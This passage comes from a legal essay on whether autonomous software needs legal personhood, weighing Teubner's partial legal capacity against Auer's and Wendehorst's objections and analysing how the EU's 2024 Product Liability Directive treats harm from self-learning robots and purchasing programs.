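The signatories' technical argument is a bigger problem for Teubner. They denied that damage by self-learning robots leaves a gap in liability. Teubner's argument for a legal status depends on that gap, because without it there is no reason to recognise the program's decisions as its own. So although Beckers and Teubner say the signatories were right to oppose the electronic person, the two sides disagree about whether that gap exists.

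### Software in business for itself

Beckers and Teubner would change their minds about full personhood if software became a digital entrepreneur, a program that pursues its own interests in the market, above all profit. In the scenario they quote, an algorithm with its own money roams the internet pursuing goals set by its creator. It sells services to companies and uses the income to buy the computing power it runs on. Such a program has no principal, so nobody would owe the clinic anything under the rule for digital assistance. The program's own assets might be the only money available, and the clinic could reach them more easily if it could sue the program as a legal person.

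This concession fits the rest of the theory, in which legal status follows the role. It also answers the complaint about dead capital, because the program would be using its money to trade. But it does not answer the other objections. A program that has just lost everything on a bad trade cannot compensate anyone, and LoPucki fears electronic persons that earn and keep their own profits. Beckers and Teubner would therefore grant full personhood where it is most dangerous. They could reply that the program would accumulate wealth anyway, and that the law should provide someone to sue.

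It may also be hard to tell when the condition is met. Even in the scenario Beckers and Teubner quote, a creator sets the goals, and a program that trades from its own account may still pass the profits to its founder. Such a founder is effectively a principal, and full personhood with limited liability would protect them from the program's debts. A court would need to determine who is ultimately entitled to the money, and Beckers and Teubner do not provide a test for this.

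The consumer agents of 2026 do not come close to meeting the condition. Fortune (2026) reported in December, in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*, that OpenAI's Dots browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts connected by the user. They can start tasks without being asked, which makes them more independent than the pharmacy's purchasing program, but they still provide only digital assistance because the user pays for the goods and keeps them. The same would be true if a user told an agent to trade shares, as long as the gains and losses were the user's.

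There have been a few experiments with software that does business on its own account. Beckers and Teubner draw on a 2021 article by the American law professor Carla Reyes, which identifies two extreme cases. Plantoid is a mechanical sculpture that collects donations in cryptocurrency and uses them to commission further sculptures, and Metronome is a cryptocurrency that programs issue automatically. Both still needed some human involvement, and most of the other organisations in the article combined human and algorithmic decisions. Reyes's examples predate the agents now on sale, so they cannot show how many programs trade for themselves in 2026, but they do show that an organisation can come close to running without people even when its software is fairly simple. The digital entrepreneur may therefore depend less on better AI than on whether someone gives a program money and gives up any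 claim to the profits.

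## Whether liability law can do without a new legal status

A court could make the pharmacy pay for the spoiled vaccines and still treat its program as equipment. The German private lawyer and legal theorist Marietta Auer (2019) made this objection in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten*, which appeared on 30 September 2019, the same day and on the same legal blog as Teubner's essay. She argued that partial legal capacity was neither necessary nor suitable for dealing with the risks he described.

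### Auer's reply to Teubner

Auer first argued that a sociological theory describing software as an actor does not make it one in law, and that rights and duties cannot be inferred from the fact that something communicates. A manufacturer, whatever its legal form, owes compensation for a defective product, so the law can assign responsibility for a collective process without creating a new legal subject. If every communicating system needed a legal status, ecosystems would need one too, and Auer said she would rather give one to forests, ponds and mudflats than to software.

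Teubner could accept most of this. He had already conceded that the law need not recognise every social actor, and his case for a legal status rests on the responsibility gap. The sociologist Alfons Bora (2019), in *Kommunikationsadressen als digitale Rechtssubjekte*, found Teubner's account of software as an actor almost compelling and added a test from linguistics. Words such as "I" and "you" change their meaning when the speaker changes. If software takes its turn in a conversation and uses them this way, people can attribute the message to the software, whether or not it has a will.

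But Bora thought that talk of "graduated" autonomy concealed the difficulty of finding a scale, and that "action" was the wrong word for what happens in a network of programs with no identifiable actor. He also left it to lawyers to decide where liability should fall, so his support does not help Teubner with the step from sociology to law, which Auer attacked. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn joined the exchange on 2 October with *Digitale Rechtssubjekte, Handlungsfähigkeit und Verantwortung aus philosophischer Sicht* (2019), published on Verfassungsblog. She praised Teubner's article as groundbreaking and examined what it assumes about agency and responsibility. Teubner separates the two, since in his scheme the program acts and the principal is responsible.

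Auer also denied that unpredictable software is autonomous in the legal sense. Builders and drivers face unpredictable outcomes too, and she saw no reason why such a technical risk should make a program a legal actor. In private law, autonomy is a person's ability to shape their own affairs responsibly, for example by concluding a binding contract. Teubner had complained that his opponents tolerate a practice they consider unconstitutional. Auer replied that there is nothing to forbid, because in law only human beings make autonomous decisions.

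Beckers and Teubner answer part of this in their 2024 book. They distinguish a machine that breaks down, such as a delivery robot with a snapped axle, from one that runs properly but decides badly, such as a robot that swerves into a cyclist, because the two pose different risks. This is a good reason for a court to judge the program's decision, but it does not show why the program must first be a legal subject. Their opening chapter responds to Auer's definition of autonomy only with a general complaint that German private lawyers deny reality when they insist that only human beings can act.

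Auer's objection to using the law of agency is more practical. Personal liability discourages human agents from exceeding their authority, but it cannot deter software. She thought it would be simpler to program software to stay within its authority than to make it respond to fictitious liability backed by fictitious capital. That is easy if the limit is a number, since the pharmacy can block every order above €5,000. It is much harder if the instruction is to buy a sensible amount, because a program that has learned its own way of weighing price against shelf life may misjudge the amount in a way nobody foresaw.

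Teubner does not need software to respond to incentives, however, because he and Beckers want to influence operators, manufacturers and programmers, who have less reason to be careful if they never pay for a program's bad decisions. This is a sound defence of vicarious liability, but it weakens the argument for a legal status, because if the purpose is to make the pharmacy more careful, a statute can simply make the pharmacy liable.

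Auer and Teubner disagree most sharply over who should bear accidental losses. Auer pointed out that compensation is the exception in private law, and that most such losses stay with whoever suffers them. She did not find this scandalous, so she did not think an uncompensated victim of software proves that the law has a gap. Beckers and Teubner replied in 2024 that it seems "almost cynical" to treat such losses as part of the victim's ordinary risk in life. The charge is not quite fair, because Auer expected the law to develop stricter duties for programming and using software, and to shift the burden of proof towards whoever controls the risk. But her comparison with ordinary accidents is weak because companies choose how many decisions to delegate to software, and they may delegate more if they do not have to pay for the damage.

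Teubner's argument from equal treatment also survives Auer's reply. Auer considered the comparison with human helpers meaningless because a program cannot be made more careful by the prospect of having to repay its principal. But encouraging care is only one purpose of holding principals liable for their helpers. The rule also protects customers, who can recover from a company whose employee breached the contract even if the employee is too poor to repay the company.

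In *Ist der Roboter haftbar?* (Forschung & Lehre, 2020), Christiane Wendehorst, a professor of private law in Vienna, rejected the electronic person but accepted the argument from equal treatment. She warned that treating machines like people even in a few respects would encourage ethically dubious confusion. She also questioned why a bank should be liable when a carefully supervised employee misjudges a customer's credit, but not when carefully supervised software does. She thought the better arguments favoured applying the rule on human helpers to highly autonomous machines by analogy. If German courts can draw that analogy, Teubner is wrong that a program must have legal capacity before it can count as a helper.

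### What the EU did instead

EU institutions also looked for ways to hold people and companies liable. In November 2019, an expert group advising the Commission concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, because the law could attribute the harm they cause to existing persons or bodies. Like Wendehorst, the group wanted operators who use technology in place of human helpers to be liable for it as they would be for the helpers. In its resolution of 20 October 2020, Parliament also saw no need for legal personality and asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. Beckers and Teubner note that the German Jurists' Forum, a congress that votes on proposals for law reform, unanimously rejected the electronic person in 2022.

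The Commission did not adopt Parliament's plan for strict liability. In September 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims obtain evidence and, in some cases, allowed courts to presume that a breach of duty had caused the harm. Victims would still have had to rely on national rules that require fault, so the proposal would not have closed the gap Teubner describes. The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal. Baeyaert attributes this to limited agreement among member states and to resistance from companies that feared lawsuits and constraints on innovation.

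The Commission's other proposal from September 2022 did become law, as the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It replaces the product liability directive of 1985 and expressly includes software among products. It entered into force on 8 December 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and member states have to apply it from 9 December 2026. It covers only products that reach the market or enter service from that date, so the cyclist cannot rely on it if the pharmacy's robot is older.

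In August, less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished adapting their laws, according to a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other member states had drafts, and those of Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were already before parliament, with adoption expected in the autumn. Seven countries, including France, had taken first steps without publishing a draft, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. The deadline matters to victims because a directive binds states rather than companies, so in a country that misses it, the cyclist generally cannot sue a manufacturer on the basis of the directive alone.

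### Teubner's case against the existing kinds of liability

Beckers and Teubner argue that fault, strict liability and product liability each leave victims of software without compensation, or compensate the wrong ones. They object that fault liability leaves a responsibility gap when software causes harm even though everyone has complied with their duties. This gap remains even if a legislature imposes more duties on the makers and users of software, as the EU did in its AI Act, and courts interpret those duties strictly.

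Wendehorst thinks that such cases are rarer than people fear. Her example is a robot lawnmower that runs over a child's foot. She argues that nobody may use a dangerous, unpredictable machine near children, so using it there will usually be a breach of duty. The same reasoning would make the pharmacy liable for a delivery robot with a poor safety record. It works less well for a robot that injures fewer people than human couriers do. A court could hardly call it careless to choose the safer option, even though that robot will eventually injure somebody.

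Strict liability would compensate that person. In Germany, however, it applies only to activities listed in statutes, such as driving and flying, and courts may not add to the list. Beckers and Teubner also oppose extending it by statute. They object that the user would have to pay even if the program made a lawful decision, and that strict liability usually covers only injury and property damage, so a victim who had lost only money would usually receive nothing. Teubner pointed out in 2019 that for some claims, such as those for harm to personality rights or to a business, a court has to weigh both sides' interests to decide whether anyone acted unlawfully.

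This is a serious objection to strict liability for financial loss. When the pharmacy's purchasing program finds a cheaper supplier, the old supplier loses a customer, and no sensible legislature would make the pharmacy compensate it. A rule that covers financial loss therefore needs a test of wrongfulness. A statute could supply one by making a company liable whenever its software makes a decision that would have been a breach of duty if an employee had made it. The clinic would recover its €100,000, the old supplier would recover nothing, and the program would have no legal capacity. Teubner could reply that a court applying this statute already treats the program as an actor. He may be right, but the dispute would then be about how to describe the rule rather than who pays.

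Auer agreed with Teubner that software did not need a special form of strict liability for the time being. She argued that nobody yet knew enough about how such software would cause damage.

Beckers and Teubner describe product liability as fault liability in disguise. In their view, a manufacturer escapes liability if it can prove that it fulfilled all its duties, so classifying software as a product does not close the liability gap. They also find it contradictory to treat a program as a defective object while judging its behaviour by standards of care.

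### The cyclist's claim under the new directive

The directive does not support their claim about duties. As under the 1985 directive, the cyclist has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer breached a duty. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires. Article 11 lists the manufacturer's defences, and having taken every possible care is not among them.

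Beckers and Teubner are more convincing on how courts will identify a defect. To decide how safe a self-steering robot should be, a court will probably compare it with other robots or with a careful courier, which comes close to asking whether the robot behaved properly. Even if this is a contradiction, it does not reduce the cyclist's compensation.

The directive also requires courts assessing a defect to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It loses this defence if the defect is due to software within its control, and a manufacturer that can still supply updates has that control. So the robot's manufacturer probably could not escape liability by showing that the robot had learned to swerve while working for the pharmacy.

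Proof is also easier. Once the cyclist presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses, if the robot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent this kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions. Reed Smith found that Finland and Sweden were planning to use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which might help claimants there but could conflict with the directive.

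A gap like the one Teubner describes could still remain, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The robot's manufacturer might argue that no test would have revealed the tendency to swerve. The cyclist could answer that engineers know such software sometimes makes bad decisions, so the defect was discoverable even if her accident was not foreseeable. The outcome may depend on where she lives, because member states can opt out of this defence. Finland has long excluded it and will continue to, while Germany is keeping it for most products.

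Her claim could also fail if the robot makes only one bad decision in a million deliveries and injures far fewer people than couriers do. A court might then conclude that nobody is entitled to expect a safer robot, and find no defect. Under Teubner's scheme, the court would assess the swerve itself, and the pharmacy would pay if a careful courier would have avoided the cyclist. As software becomes safer, cases like this will probably make up a larger share of the remaining accidents.

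### Losses that the directive leaves out

The directive covers the cyclist's broken wrist and the month's earnings she lost as a result. It would not help the clinic, because only natural persons can claim and the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, such as the clinic's vaccines. The clinic would have to sue the pharmacy for breach of contract under national law, where it would again face the rule that a program cannot be a helper.

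The directive's largest omission is purely financial loss. Beckers and Teubner illustrate their three liability rules with an investor's trading losses, a false accusation in the press and a stock market crash, and the directive covers none of the resulting losses as such. The person accused could claim for a medically recognised psychological injury, but not for a ruined reputation alone. The 2022 proposal on AI liability might have helped some of these victims to prove their cases, because it relied on national law to determine which losses count. The proposal was withdrawn, so they must rely on existing national law.

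Interconnected software also remains difficult for liability law. If several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must also consider how other products used with it could foreseeably affect it. But the victim still has to identify at least one defective product, which may be impossible if every program worked as intended and the damage came from how the programs interacted.

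The directive's list of liable parties also omits the user of the software. The pharmacy would count as a manufacturer only in special cases, such as if it developed the robot for its own use. If the real manufacturer is insolvent, the cyclist may be left with nothing unless her country has a compensation scheme. Member states may set up such a scheme, preferably without public money. It would resemble the compensation fund that Parliament suggested in 2017.

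Member states can still fill most of these gaps. They may not make the rules on defective products stricter or more lenient than the directive allows, but the directive does not affect contractual claims or claims based on something other than a defect. Germany could therefore make companies liable for their software as they are for their employees, either through Teubner's partial legal capacity or through the analogy that Wendehorst prefers.
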